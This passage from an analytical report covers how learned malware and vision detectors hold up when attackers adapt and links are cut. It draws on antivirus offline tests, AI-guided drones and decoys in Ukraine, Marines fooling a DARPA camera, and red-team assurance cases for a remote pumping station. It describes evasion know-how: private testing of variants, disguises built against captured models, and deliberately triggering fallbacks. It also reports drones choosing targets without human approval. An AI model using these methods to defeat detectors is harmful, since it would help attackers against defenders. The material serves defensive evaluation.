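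This changes one of the arguments for expecting only simple attacks. Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at Sophos, once argued that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces many different attacks without an obvious common trait, rather than optimising an altered input. Apruzzese and colleagues quote him to explain why criminals might not bother. The program at the centre of the laboratory was an attempt to build such a tool, with AI agents doing part of the work.

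Private testing also hides an attacker's failures. An attacker can test 50 variants of a file in a laboratory, discard the 49 that a product catches, and use the remaining one against every company that runs the same product. Only 2% of the variants evaded the product in testing, but the chosen file has a much higher chance of getting through. It may still fail, because a customer's settings can differ from the laboratory's and other defences may stop it.

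The calculation does not apply to variants that share a trait the product recognises, and Unit 42's seven detected versions may be an example. Testing is also risky for the attacker, because a connected product can report what it detects, which is how Sophos found the laboratory.

### What incidents can show

Security companies learn about attackers mostly from activity that stands out. Cloudflare's staff noticed thousands of odd comments, Sophos received alerts, and a detector had rated the phishing pages as suspicious, but not suspicious enough to block. Cisco Talos based a separate analysis of how attackers use AI on prompt logs that the attackers had left on computers. More careful attackers leave less evidence, so known incidents probably overrepresent crude and unsuccessful evasion.

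The bias could be large. Suppose investigators discover half of all successful simple attacks but only one in twenty of the sophisticated ones. If they have found 100 simple attacks and one sophisticated attack, the real numbers would be about 200 and 20. Sophisticated attacks would make up 9% of the total, not the 1% in the records. Nobody knows the real discovery rates, so the bias can't be corrected.

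Even when investigators have the malicious file, they may be unable to tell how the attacker made it. Extra content copied from a harmless program looks much the same whether the attacker chose it by guesswork or with a gradient. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that it is practically impossible to prove that attackers never use gradients, and they ask for forensic methods that could recognise optimised inputs.

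The incidents are still informative, because an intrusion that no detector noticed may come to light when a ransom note appears or money goes missing, and investigators can then trace how the attacker got in. If attacks like those in the research literature were a leading cause of such losses, some would probably have surfaced by now. Their apparent absence from the incident database that Apruzzese and colleagues searched suggests that simpler methods have usually been enough. But it is little evidence of how well a product would withstand an attacker who needed more than simple methods.

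Incidents also cannot supply an attack success rate, because only the criminal groups know how many attempts they made. A company could estimate the rate better by having analysts inspect a random sample of all the pages its detector passed as harmless, not just the uncertain ones. This would be slow, because if one such page in 10,000 were phishing, analysts would have to read about 10,000 pages to find each one.

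## What is lost when the system is cut off and the enemy adapts?

A security system that loses its connection stops receiving what its maker has learned since the last update, and nobody outside can correct its mistakes. The effect varies widely. In a March 2026 antivirus test, one product's scan missed 4,390 of 10,000 malicious files offline and 1,180 online, while another's missed 240 either way. In war, the enemy cuts the connection deliberately and keeps changing its disguises. Soldiers and manufacturers report that machine vision helps drones hit targets despite jamming, and both sides in Ukraine use many decoys, but there are hardly any measured success rates for the drones or the decoys.

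### What a connection supplies

Disconnected operation means running without a reliable link to cloud services, updates or human supervisors. A device loses cloud verdicts immediately, while the harm from missing updates is small on the first day and grows each week.

| What the connection supplies | Effect of losing it on detection | Effect of losing it on recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud verdicts | The device has only its own models and lists, so misses and false alarms may both rise | A wrong verdict stands until the link returns |
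| Updates | Misses increase as new threats appear | The maker may fix a weakness, but the fix doesn't reach the device |
| Human review | Uncertain cases get an automatic answer | Nobody overrules a mistake or responds to an alarm |
| Other sensors' data | One deceived sensor can settle the result | Operators have less evidence of what really happened |
| Reports of new attacks | A trick that has already worked elsewhere may work again | The maker doesn't learn that this device failed |

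In the study by Joyce and colleagues, antivirus products learned to detect some malicious files only after updates. A computer that never received those updates would probably have kept missing many of the files. Reports help the maker as well as the user. For example, alerts led Sophos to the criminals' testing laboratory.

A lost link can also make a system fail even when its detector works perfectly. If the camera at the warehouse gate recognises an intruder but the alarm never reaches the guard, the system has failed.

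### Twenty antivirus products, online and offline

AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test March 2026* (2026) gives online and offline results for the same products and files. The laboratory collected recent, widespread malware until the beginning of February and grouped similar variants so that no single program dominated the test set. In early March it installed 20 consumer products on Windows 11 computers, with default settings and the latest updates. Each product scanned the files offline and online. The testers then ran every file that all the scans had missed, this time only online, and counted the computer as compromised if the product didn't prevent or reverse all the file's changes.

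The next table gives the scanning results for nine of the products as missed files per 10,000. The laboratory rounds its percentages to one decimal place, so these counts could be off by about five.

| Product | Missed by offline scan | Missed by online scan | Compromised when run online | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 4,390 | 1,180 | 83 | 54 |
| Quick Heal | 2,960 | 1,170 | 50 | 16 |
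| Sophos | 1,450 | 320 | 41 | 19 |
| Trend Micro | 1,440 | 660 | 91 | 8 |
| McAfee | 1,390 | 80 | 3 | 14 |
| Microsoft | 1,080 | 190 | 7 | 3 |
| Kaspersky | 790 | 220 | 3 | 2 |
| Bitdefender | 240 | 240 | 6 | 4 |
| F-Secure | 140 | 90 | 2 | 19 |

McAfee's online scan missed fewer files than any other product's. Offline, it missed about 17 times as many and ranked sixteenth out of 20. Its online result would therefore be a poor guide for a buyer whose computer is often disconnected.

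Most products lost much less. Across all 20, the median number of missed files rose from 220 online to 370 offline. Five products missed the same number online and offline, but four of them (Bitdefender, G Data, Total Defense and VIPRE) use Bitdefender's engine. Half of the products depend on one of three shared engines, so the test covers about 13 separate designs rather than 20.

A product that misses fewer files may also raise more false alarms. F-Secure's product missed 100 fewer files offline than Bitdefender's, but it raised 19 false alarms compared with Bitdefender's 4. AV-Comparatives doesn't publish separate false alarm counts for offline use, but it warns that they can be higher, because a disconnected product can't check a file against the vendor's online list of harmless programs, and some products may scan more aggressively without a connection.

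### What the offline figures leave out

The offline figures cover only scanning, because the laboratory did not run the files offline. With a connection, Panda's scans missed more than a thousand of the 10,000 files, but only 83 compromised the computer, because the product stopped most of the others when they ran. If Panda's behavioural detection works just as well without the cloud, a few hundred of these files might infect an offline customer's computer. If the detection depends entirely on the cloud, as many as 4,390 could.

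The figures are baseline miss rates, since nobody had adapted the samples to a particular product. Song and colleagues did adapt files to four products, but only on disconnected computers, so we don't know how many of those files cloud detection would have caught.

AV-Comparatives reached a final set of 10,000 by removing some samples that every product had detected, starting with the oldest. This raised the miss rates, but probably by very little, because the laboratory describes the original collection as only slightly larger and at one point gives the size of the set as 10,030.

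The products were also freshly updated, so the test measures the loss of the cloud, not of updates. A ship's computer after three months at sea would have an older detector as well as no cloud, and might do considerably worse. The age of the files also favoured the offline scans, because vendors had had at least a month to add them to the data stored on customers' computers. Even Bitdefender's product might have needed its connection to detect malware released that morning.

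The results also don't show how well learned models work alone. Microsoft's product missed 1,080 files offline and 190 online, but the difference could come from learned models in the cloud or from reputation services and cloud-based signatures, which AV-Comparatives lists among the things a disconnected product loses.

An average over connected and disconnected periods would be misleading if the attacker can cut the connection. Suppose Panda's product is offline 1% of the time. Its average scanning miss rate is then

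0.99 × 11.8% + 0.01 × 43.9% ≈ 12.1%

which is hardly worse than its online rate. But an attacker who first disconnects the computer, or who brings the file on a USB stick to a machine with no connection, faces a miss rate of 43.9% every time. AV-Comparatives adds that a working internet connection doesn't guarantee that a product can reach its cloud service, so a customer may be in the offline column without knowing it.

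### Security for computers that are never connected

Factories, power stations and water plants often keep their control computers off the internet permanently, an arrangement known as an air gap. In January 2026 the same laboratory tested security products for such sites, under the rules in AV-Comparatives' *Operational Technology (OT) Certification Test 2026* (2026). The tests assume that an attacker already has access to a Windows 10 computer and brings malicious software on a USB stick. To earn a certificate, a product had to block all five of these attacks:

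- a malicious program that carries the descriptive details of a trusted application
- the same kind of program with an invalid digital certificate
- the same kind of program, signed with a valid certificate that had leaked
- a trusted program that loads a malicious library
- a trusted program to which the attacker has added malicious code

The product also had to let a legitimate update from a USB stick finish without breaking the updated application, so a vendor couldn't pass by blocking everything. Vendors chose their settings in advance, couldn't change them once testing began, and had one attempt for the year.

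The two products that passed, according to AV-Comparatives, were Trellix Endpoint Security and Kaspersky Industrial CyberSecurity for Nodes. The laboratory publishes reports only on products that pass and doesn't say how many entered, so the pass rate is unknown.

The test also has too few trials to show that the failure rate is low. Even if the five attacks were independent and typical of those the product would face, a perfect result would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to 45% (at 95% confidence). The single update is even weaker evidence of how often the product would interrupt legitimate work.

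The certificates are weak evidence for learned detectors in particular. Trellix's configuration set the machine-learning scan to "high", but it also blocked the creation of any file ending in .exe, the usual ending for a Windows program, whether or not the program was harmful. AV-Comparatives credits most of the blocking to a module called Adaptive Threat Protection but doesn't separate the contribution of its learned parts from that of its rules. The .exe rule might also have interfered with a different update that created new programs.

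Kaspersky's product relied largely on a list of permitted programs. Before the test, it recorded which software belonged on the computer, reported violations for a while without blocking them, and then switched to blocking. Its link to Kaspersky's cloud was off, and staff installed updates by hand. AV-Comparatives reports that the list and heuristic analysis did most of the blocking.

A list of permitted programs suits a control computer that runs the same few applications for years. The product checks whether a program is on the list, not whether it resembles malware, so the list doesn't go out of date when someone writes new malware. An office laptop whose user installs new software every month would need constant changes to the list. An attacker can also try to hide inside a permitted program, so the last two of the five attacks are the most relevant to this defence.

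### Drones that lose their pilots

After visiting Ukraine, Scharre (2024) observed in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence* that most drones there are remotely piloted and useless without their radio link. *Forbes* (Euromaidan Press, 2025) relays an estimate that jamming brings down at least half of first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by live video, before they reach their targets.

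Machine vision can take over two of the drone's jobs that depend on a signal, navigation and terminal guidance. For navigation, a system described in IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* uses a neural network to locate the drone by comparing the view from a downward-facing camera with stored satellite images. It can recognise a crossroads, for example, and correct the drone's position. In terminal guidance, the pilot selects a target and software steers the drone through the last part of the flight, even if the link fails.

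The term "AI guidance" covers very different kinds of software. In the demonstration Scharre watched, the program locked onto a patch of pixels and kept it centred in the picture, without any sophisticated machine learning. A program like that doesn't classify what it is following, so the attack success rates of learned detectors don't apply to it. Other systems compare the camera image with stored examples of targets, as the military analyst Oleksii Hetman explains in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*.

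Ukraine ordered nearly two million drones in 2024, but only 10,000 of them, about half of one percent, definitely used AI guidance (Breaking Defense, 2025). By August 2026, many Ukrainian drones could hold a target after losing the pilot's signal, according to a former drone operator in El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*.

### How much does machine vision help under jamming?

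The most detailed claim comes from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS based on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers. It estimates that around 10–20% of drone attacks hit without autonomous navigation and 70–80% hit with it, which would let units hit a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine.

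A Ukrainian official gave a different starting point, putting the hit rate of most FPV units at 30–50%, and as low as 10% for new pilots, according to a Reuters report relayed by The Christian Science Monitor. If most units start at 30–50%, a rate of 80% would be an improvement of about 1.6 to 2.7 times, not the three to four times that CSIS gives. The official only predicted that AI-guided drones could reach about 80%. Euromaidan Press reports 80% as a claim by developers, alongside mixed results from a National Guard drone unit commander who had tested such drones.

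None of these accounts gives the number of flights behind its figure or the exact rule for which flights count. If developers count only drones that got close enough to lock onto a target, and jamming brings down half before that point, an 80% hit rate becomes 40% per launch (0.5 × 0.8). The rate also depends on what counts as a hit. CSIS says Ukrainian forces expect autonomous drones to strike within a "reasonable radius" of the target rather than at a precise point on it, which is easier than hitting a tank's engine, as a skilled pilot might try to do.

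The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) is much more sceptical. It quotes a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine-vision drones for almost two years and calls the technology "raw". He says the drones have trouble following moving targets and that FPV cameras can't recognise a target 500 metres away. CSIS gives an average recognition range of one kilometre in combat and two in the best conditions. The accounts may describe different drones and cameras, but they also come from people with different interests. Manufacturers supplied part of CSIS's evidence, and a manufacturer who admits to problems has less reason to exaggerate.

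Both armies also adopted a simpler answer to jamming: fibre-optic drones, which trail a thin cable back to the pilot. The cable keeps the pilot connected, so the drone doesn't have to recognise anything itself. The institute reports that both sides turned to these drones while machine vision was still immature.

Some evidence comes from individual attacks. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot recalls hitting what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away, and says it would have been impossible without AI-assisted targeting. In footage from January 2024, a Russian Lancet-3 drone locks onto an armoured vehicle, then swerves at the last moment and hits a pile of debris. These cases show that such hits and misses can happen, but not how often, and the footage doesn't show why the drone swerved.

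### Who corrects the machine's choice?

When a drone loses its link, no person can review what it does during the most dangerous part of the flight. Dmytro Zhluktenko, the former operator quoted in El HuffPost, says that every system now in use keeps people substantially involved, especially in choosing the target. The software only finishes an attack that a person has begun. An expert interviewed by UNN expects people to stay involved, because a drone that flies 200 kilometres alone could make a mistake and endanger its own side or civilians.

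On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) reports that analysis of the wreckage showed the drone had chosen its target itself with an AI system, but doesn't say who did the analysis or how. The Institute for the Study of War also mentions a Russian drone that reportedly selects targets without an operator's approval.

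If these reports are right, no one can correct a disconnected drone's mistake. In a connected system, a pilot who sees that the drone has locked onto a bus can still steer it away. The false alarm rate therefore matters more as the link becomes less reliable, but the published hit rates don't include false alarms. A drone that strikes something on every flight could have an excellent hit rate and still often strike the wrong thing.

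### Decoys, mannequins and tyres

A decoy causes a false alarm, so the enemy wastes a weapon on a worthless object, while a disguise makes the detector miss a real target.

Both sides in Ukraine use decoys in large numbers. The Russian version of an article by the journalist Peter Suciu, *Война муляжей и мистификаций* (2025), cites a BBC report that more than half of the weapons of some types in Ukraine are fakes. It also reports that Russia launched 810 drones on 7 September 2025, and that half were imitations that air defences couldn't tell from armed drones. If defenders can't tell the two apart, they waste about half of the interceptors they fire at such a wave.

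It is harder to show that a decoy has deceived a learned model. In January 2026 a Russian drone destroyed a mock-up of an F-16 fighter at a Ukrainian airfield. The attack was filmed, and the Russian unit admitted the mistake, according to Večernji list's *Neugodno iznenađenje* (2026). The decoy worked, but the article doesn't say that machine vision chose the target. A person watching a video feed may have made the mistake.

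Russian troops have also put uniformed mannequins beside mock machine guns on pickup trucks along supply roads. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* says they are probably meant for Ukrainian drones with machine vision, but adds that there is no reliable data on whether they work. CSIS says AI software can see through decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, but neither source reports a test.

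The best-known disguise is the car tyres that Russia began laying on its bombers in 2023. Satellite images show them on the wings and bodies of Tu-95s at the Engels-2 air base. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) treats remarks by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, as confirmation of the tyres' purpose. Moore said that many computer vision models have difficulty identifying a plane with tyres on its wings. She gave no success rate and didn't say that the tyres had ever caused a missile to miss a bomber.

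SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?* points out that Russia has never explained the tyres. They didn't protect the bombers that Ukrainian drones attacked in June 2025 in Operation Spider's Web, but that attack didn't use image-matching missiles, so it isn't a fair test of the tyres against them. Ukraine says that some of the drones continued using AI after losing their link, but this is Ukraine's claim about its own operation.

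### The race between retraining and disguise

Moore's main concern was speed. If it takes six months to retrain a model to recognise planes with tyres on their wings, the enemy can put something else there the next day. CSIS similarly says that target recognition models in Ukraine need continual new data from the battlefield to stay accurate.

A simple model shows how much the delay matters. Suppose the enemy adopts a new disguise every C days, each new disguise defeats the current model, and the defender needs R days to notice it, retrain the model and deliver the update. The share of time in which the enemy has a working disguise is

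R / C, up to a maximum of 1

If the enemy changes its disguise every 30 days, a defender who needs three days to field an updated model is exposed 10% of the time. A defender who needs 180 days is always exposed, however good each new model is when it is finished. This calculation is pessimistic in one respect, because a new disguise rarely works every time, but it also assumes that the defender notices each change.

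When an enemy adopts a new disguise, disconnected devices take longer to get a model that can detect it. Even if the maker retrains the model overnight, a device that connects only once every 90 days may have to wait that long for the update. The maker may also take longer to notice the disguise, because the devices that encounter it can't report their failures while disconnected. A high detection rate measured before deployment is little help in estimating either delay.

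CSIS reports that Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets, partly so that the models can run on cheap chips and partly so that engineers can update them quickly. But small datasets are more likely to leave out whatever the enemy tries next.

### Eight Marines and a robot

A US military experiment shows how fast people can find such a gap. Scharre describes it in his book *Four Battlegrounds*, and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells it. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was developing a system to detect people approaching a squad in a city. A group of Marines spent six days walking around in front of it to provide training data. On the seventh day, they tried to reach and touch the robot undetected.

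All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held the branches of a fir tree in front of him. The article doesn't explain what the other three did. The model had learned to recognise people walking, and these people didn't look like that. Engineers call this distributional shift, a difference between the training data and the conditions of use.

All eight attempts succeeded, an attack success rate of 100%. If the attempts had been independent, the true rate would have been at least 69% (at 95% confidence). But the Marines worked in pairs and could share ideas, so there were fewer than eight independent trials. The account also gives no baseline miss rate. If the detector also missed people who simply walked up to it that day, the somersaults were less effective than they appeared.

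The article tells the story secondhand, drawing on Scharre's book, in which Phil Root of DARPA recalls the test from memory. Scharre warned that the test doesn't represent what the technology could do in 2023, and detectors have improved since. A modern detector trained on millions of pictures might well recognise a man behind a small tree.

The Marines' advantages are still relevant. They didn't need gradients or access to the model's parameters. They had watched the system for days, could guess what it had learned, and were free to try anything that might work. The system could not learn from the first cardboard box before the next one arrived.

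### What a captured device gives away

A drone that has to recognise a target without a communications link must carry the whole detector: the model's parameters, the software that prepares the camera image, and the detection threshold. Anyone who recovers a working device and gets past its protection has all three, which is white-box access.

Jamming can help the enemy capture machine-vision modules. A remotely piloted drone that loses its signal usually crashes in open country, according to Breaking Defense. A drone with a machine-vision module may fail in the same way, and the module can survive if the warhead doesn't explode.

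An enemy who captures a module can compute which changes to an object's appearance would lower its detection score most. The enemy can also test disguises in private, as the criminals' laboratory tested malware. If the other devices run the same model, a disguise that works against the captured module should work against all of them, though patterns designed on a computer usually become less effective on a real vehicle in mud and rain.

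The Cylance bypass was the civilian equivalent. AV-Comparatives points out that malware authors can't adapt as quickly to protection that a vendor keeps in the cloud. A customer who wants good offline protection therefore has to accept that attackers can adapt to it faster. The products that lost the least protection without a connection may be those that store the most detection data on the customer's machine.

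Encryption makes a captured device harder to exploit. CSIS reports that Ukrainian companies encrypt the software on their drones, and that an enemy can copy the hardware within weeks but needs much longer to reproduce the software. However, a device has to decrypt its model to use it, so a skilled attacker may be able to recover the model while it runs. Even if that fails, the attacker can run a black-box attack with unlimited queries by showing pictures to the sealed module and watching whether it locks on.

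The enemy may not always need a captured device. CSIS also reports that Ukrainian engineers build on open-source vision models to save time and money. An enemy who correctly guesses which public model a drone uses could develop a disguise on a free copy, and that disguise would be more likely to work against the drone than one developed on an unrelated model.

Public evidence confirms that both sides study wreckage, but not that anyone has extracted a working model from it and designed a disguise against that model. The Institute for the Study of War lists the parts reported in one Russian drone, including a high-resolution camera, a computer module for processing video and a drive with more than 100 gigabytes of storage. In its report about Zaporizhzhia, LB.ua also draws a conclusion about how the drone selected its target. Neither source describes anyone going further, but an army that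 had done so would have good reason to keep it secret, so the lack of public reports is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

After the enemy captures a device, the remedy is to replace the model on every other device with a version different enough that the enemy's disguise no longer works. Devices in contact with their maker can receive the new model within hours, but those that are cut off keep running the one the enemy has already studied.

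## What evidence would justify relying on these systems without outside help?

Relying on a detector without outside help requires test results for the whole system. In those tests, attackers should be free to adapt, and the site's outside connection should stay cut for as long as the site might have to operate alone. Current standards and military test rules call for parts of this evidence, but none sets a pass mark. A learned detector can still be worth using before the evidence is complete, provided that simpler controls keep working when it fails.

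### Claims, arguments and evidence

Engineers can organise such evidence in an assurance case, which Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) define in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a claim about a system is true. Most of them work in the Pentagon's AI office, and they propose the framework for US defence projects. Every assurance case in the framework starts from the claim that, within its defined scope, the system will do what its owners intend without unacceptable risks throughout its life.

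Nobody can directly test the broad claim that a system is safe to rely on without outside help, so developers divide it into smaller claims that a test can support or refute. They then explain why the test results would support each claim. For example, 300 staged break-ins support a claim about real break-ins only if real intruders would behave much like the testers. Developers have to write that assumption down, which lets sceptics challenge it.

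Developers first write the claims and decide what evidence would count and who will judge it. They then test, fix and retest the system until the people responsible accept the case. Once the system is in use, they monitor it and reassess it at regular intervals, after major changes and whenever an unexpected risk appears.

Kapusta and colleagues want a single case because separate inspections can each approve a system that is unsafe as a whole. Penetration testers may look only for familiar software flaws, while a safety board confirms that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable. Neither would discover that a printed patch in front of the camera can make the robot move dangerously.

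The framework sets no acceptable level of risk and prescribes no test method, and Kapusta and colleagues concede that developers need more detail before they can apply it. A project could therefore produce a well-supported case for a claim too weak to matter. To prevent this, the operator has to set numerical limits on acceptable risk before testing starts.

### A worked example: the pumping station

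Consider a water pumping station in the mountains where two caretakers live. Four cameras watch the fence, and a learned detector alerts the caretakers when a person appears. Technicians bring software on USB sticks, and a malware detector on the control computer scans it. A satellite link normally carries updates and alarms, but a storm or an attacker can cut it. The operator begins by stating four things (the figures are invented):

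| What the operator states | Example |
|---|---|
| Tolerable loss | A 2% chance per year that an attack stops the pumps for more than a day |
| Attacker's resources | Three people, $50,000, six months to prepare, copies of the camera and the malware detector, and a jammer, but no help from staff |
| Longest time without contact | 30 days |
| Acceptable false alarms | One camera alarm a day, and one harmless file blocked in every 2,000 |

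How good the system has to be depends on how much loss the operator can tolerate. If the operator expects two serious attempts a year and can tolerate about one success every 50 years, each attempt may succeed at most about 1% of the time. That limit applies to the whole attempt, from crossing the fence to stopping the pumps, so the cameras may miss more than 1% of intruders if other defenses stop enough of the ones they miss.

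The acceptable number of camera alarms depends on how many the caretakers can check. Four cameras that each analyse five frames a second produce about 1.7 million frames a day. Even a false alarm rate of 0.1% per frame would result in about 1,700 false alarms a day.

The operator then assigns each claim a test and the result that would support the claim. The results in the first four rows give 95% confidence.

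| Claim | Test | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1% of intruders reach the pumps | Staged break-ins by people the detector has never seen | 299 attempts, no successes |
| Fewer than 1% of malicious files run | New malware, altered to evade a copy of the detector | 299 unrelated files, none runs |
| The cameras raise less than one false alarm a day | Normal operation, repeated in each season | At most 20 false alarms in 30 days |
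| The scanner blocks fewer than one harmless file in 2,000 | Software that technicians actually use | About 6,000 files, none blocked |
| All of this still holds after 30 days alone | The same tests with an old model and no link | The same results |
| The site can recover by itself | Drills in which testers disable the control computer | Pumps running again within a day, every time |

### The burden of proof

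By the earlier calculation for clean results, an operator needs at least 299 failed attempts in a row to support a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence. If one attempt succeeds, the operator needs 473 attempts in total to support the same claim, and if two succeed, 628.

A good system can easily fail this test. If 0.5% of intruders get through, half the permitted rate, the site has a 22% chance of stopping all 299 attempts. If 0.1% get through, the chance is 74%.

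At 20 staged break-ins a day, a test of 299 attempts takes 15 days. If the operator wants equally strong evidence for daylight, clear nights, fog and snow separately, it needs 1,196 attempts over 60 days. The attempts also have to be independent, so one tester can't walk the same route 299 times.

Repeating the test until the system passes would also weaken the evidence. A site with a true miss rate of exactly 1% passes a single test about 5% of the time but has roughly an even chance of passing at least once in 14 tests. The assurance case therefore has to include the failed tests as well.

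### Why the testers have to adapt

A test in which every attack fails is evidence only about the kinds of attack the testers tried. If all the testers walked upright, 299 failed attempts are no evidence of whether the system would detect a person crawling under a cardboard box, which is how two of the Marines in DARPA's experiment reached the robot. One disguise that nearly always works could still defeat the site's security, and it would probably fall outside any robustness certificate.

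An adaptive red team searches for a disguise that the detector misses. The operator gives the team the same money, equipment and preparation time as the attacker in its threat model, and lets the team change its method after every failure. Because each attempt depends on earlier ones, the attempts can't be used to calculate a miss rate. Testers instead repeat the team's best attack in fresh trials to measure how often it works. If the team finds nothing, the operator has learned only that this team failed with these resources.

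The team's report also has to connect each successful attack to a claim. Allahbakhsh and colleagues want such reports to state the attacker's capabilities, the interface used, what the AI did, how often the attack worked, which objective it defeated and how to fix the weakness. Otherwise the operator may know that someone reached the pumps but not whether the camera, the caretakers or the lock failed.

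Updates can make all these results out of date. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets rules for operational tests of AI-enabled US military systems. According to the manual, training a model several times on the same data may produce a different model each time. The manual also requires testers to consider the effects of compressing a model to run on other hardware. For example, a result for a vendor's full-size model may not apply to the compressed copy that runs on a camera's own small processor.

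Thorough testing is slow compared with how often software changes. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the Munich research institute fortiss, describes military hardware that lasts for decades and software that has to change within days. If the pumping station's vendor sent a new model every week, a 15-day test would always finish on an outdated version.

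Sofia and colleagues recommend incremental certification, in which engineers record which evidence supports which claim and, after a change, repeat only the tests it affects. This should work well for a new satellite modem. It helps less with a retrained detector, because retraining can change the model's output for any input. The operator then has to either update the detector less often or accept weaker evidence.

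### Tests with the connection cut

Testers have to disconnect a site to learn how it will perform after 30 days offline. They install the version of the detector that was current 30 days ago, cut every link, and try malware that has appeared since. They also run the same files through an up-to-date detector. The difference between the two miss rates shows how much protection the site loses as the model ages. Because the testers don't have to wait for the model to age, they can also try versions that are 60 or 90 days old.

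Next, the testers disable sensors. With four cameras and two door sensors, there are six ways to lose one and 15 ways to lose two, so the testers can try them all. In each case, an intruder should still set off an alarm, and the caretakers should find out quickly that a sensor has failed.

In the captured-device test, the operator gives one red team a camera from the site and a month to study it, while another team works without one. If the team with the camera does much better, the site's security depends on nobody stealing a camera. The testers should also check whether passwords stored in the camera open anything else, and whether loading a different model onto the remaining cameras defeats the disguise the team developed. If the link is down, that model has to be on site already or arrive by road.

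Another test combines the attacks. The team jams the satellite link and dazzles two cameras, and while both caretakers are checking the fence, one team member carries an infected USB stick to the control room. Separate tests of the cameras and the malware detector wouldn't show that two caretakers are too few to respond to simultaneous attacks in different places.

Finally, the site has to recover without help. The testers infect the control computer, and the caretakers restore it from a copy kept at the station. The testers time the recovery and check that the malicious program is gone and the records of the attack have survived. The restored computer still has the weakness that let the attacker in, so the testers should attack again immediately.

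### Self-monitoring and fallback behaviour

When no supervisor is in contact, the system has to detect its own problems. Sofia and colleagues recommend that it continuously check its computing power, energy, bandwidth and confidence. If it leaves the conditions under which engineers validated it, a fallback they chose in advance takes over. The fallback should be limited and cautious, and should hand control back to the operator as soon as contact or confidence returns.

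Sofia and colleagues point out that in defence or a crisis, doing nothing can itself be a failure, so the conventional safety practice of halting a system outside its tested range isn't always the cautious choice. At the pumping station, the control computer could refuse all new files if the malware detector stopped working, since most updates can wait. But if the pumps stopped whenever the camera system reported low confidence, a town could run out of water. A better fallback would be to lock the pump house and wake a caretaker while the pumps kept running.

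A model's confidence is also a poor guide to whether someone is deceiving it. The image model described earlier labelled an altered school bus an ostrich with 97% confidence. Self-monitoring is more useful for problems such as a dead camera or a lost link, which can be detected without relying on the model's judgement.

An attacker may trigger the fallback on purpose. Someone outside the fence could dazzle a camera with a bright lamp 20 times a night. If a caretaker spends half an hour on each alarm, that is ten hours of work a night, and after a few nights the caretakers may switch the alarm off. An attacker who can crash the malware detector could similarly block an urgent repair. An attacker with a jammer can choose when the system enters and leaves the fallback.

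The red team should therefore attack the fallback too, by finding the easiest way to trigger it and then trying to reach the pumps while it is active. The site passes only if it meets the same 1% limit in that state. Regardless of the result, the fallback shouldn't unlock a door or silence an alarm, and control should return only to someone who has proved their identity.

### What programmes and standards require

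One of DARPA's two programmes in this area is GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), which Sofia and colleagues say develops ways to evaluate attacks on learned vision and autonomy systems. They cite it as a sign that researchers recognise the problem, not for any measurements.

SABER is closer to what the pumping station needs, because its red team attacks complete systems. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, plans two nine-month exercises, one with a self-driving ground vehicle and one with a drone that can finish its mission without a pilot. The team may combine physical tricks, attacks on the model, hacking and electronic interference, and it runs experiments after one, three, six and nine months. Bastian scores the team's effectiveness as

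R = 1 / (θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C)

For the ground vehicle, P is its average speed under attack divided by its normal average speed. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, on normalised scales, and the weights θ add up to 1. Suppose a vehicle that normally averages 20 km/h slows to 5 km/h, so P is 0.25. If T and C are both 0.5 and the weights are equal, R is 2.4. Bastian wants R to be 40% higher in the last experiment than in the first, so if the first gave 2.4, the target would be 3.36.

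R measures the red team rather than the vehicle, so it can rise because attacks take fewer resources, even if the vehicle performs exactly as before. P would therefore be more useful in an assurance case. SABER also counts only attacks that make the AI misbehave. It would not count cutting the cable between a camera and the caretakers, although that could defeat the pumping station.

The two DARPA documents cited here describe plans rather than results. *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) says that most demonstrations of attacks have taken place in laboratories, where researchers control the data and can see inside the model. The programme page, *SABER*, describes the operational security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems as largely unknown.

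Sofia and colleagues report a similar gap in civilian research. OpenSBT, a tool that automatically searches for situations in which a driving system fails, has worked for emergency braking in two simulators. Tests with jamming, false signals and blocked sensors are still to come.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), or EN 304 223, is a civilian European standard for AI systems in general. It separates requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should"). Companies must design systems to withstand attacks, unexpected inputs and failures, and test them before release and again before deployment. They must also have contingency plans for systems that can't receive updates, and write and test a recovery plan.

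A company could comply with the standard without using independent testers, running new security tests after a major update or being able to restore a known good state, because these are only recommendations. The standard also sets no minimum number of attacks that a system has to withstand.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, is a shared vocabulary for attacks and defences, not a test that a product can pass. ETSI's standard lists the taxonomy's 2023 edition as background reading.

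The US manual is stricter about how testers work. They must keep a separate set of test data that covers unfamiliar conditions and that developers never see, and they must evaluate the model as part of the whole system, together with its human users. Tests of whether a system can survive in combat must include data poisoning, evasion and attempts to extract information. The programme manager must also decide in advance what would trigger new tests once the system is in use.

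The manual focuses on models that learn from labelled examples, which suits the camera and the malware detector. It excludes generative AI, so it wouldn't cover the language models that some companies use to inspect code.

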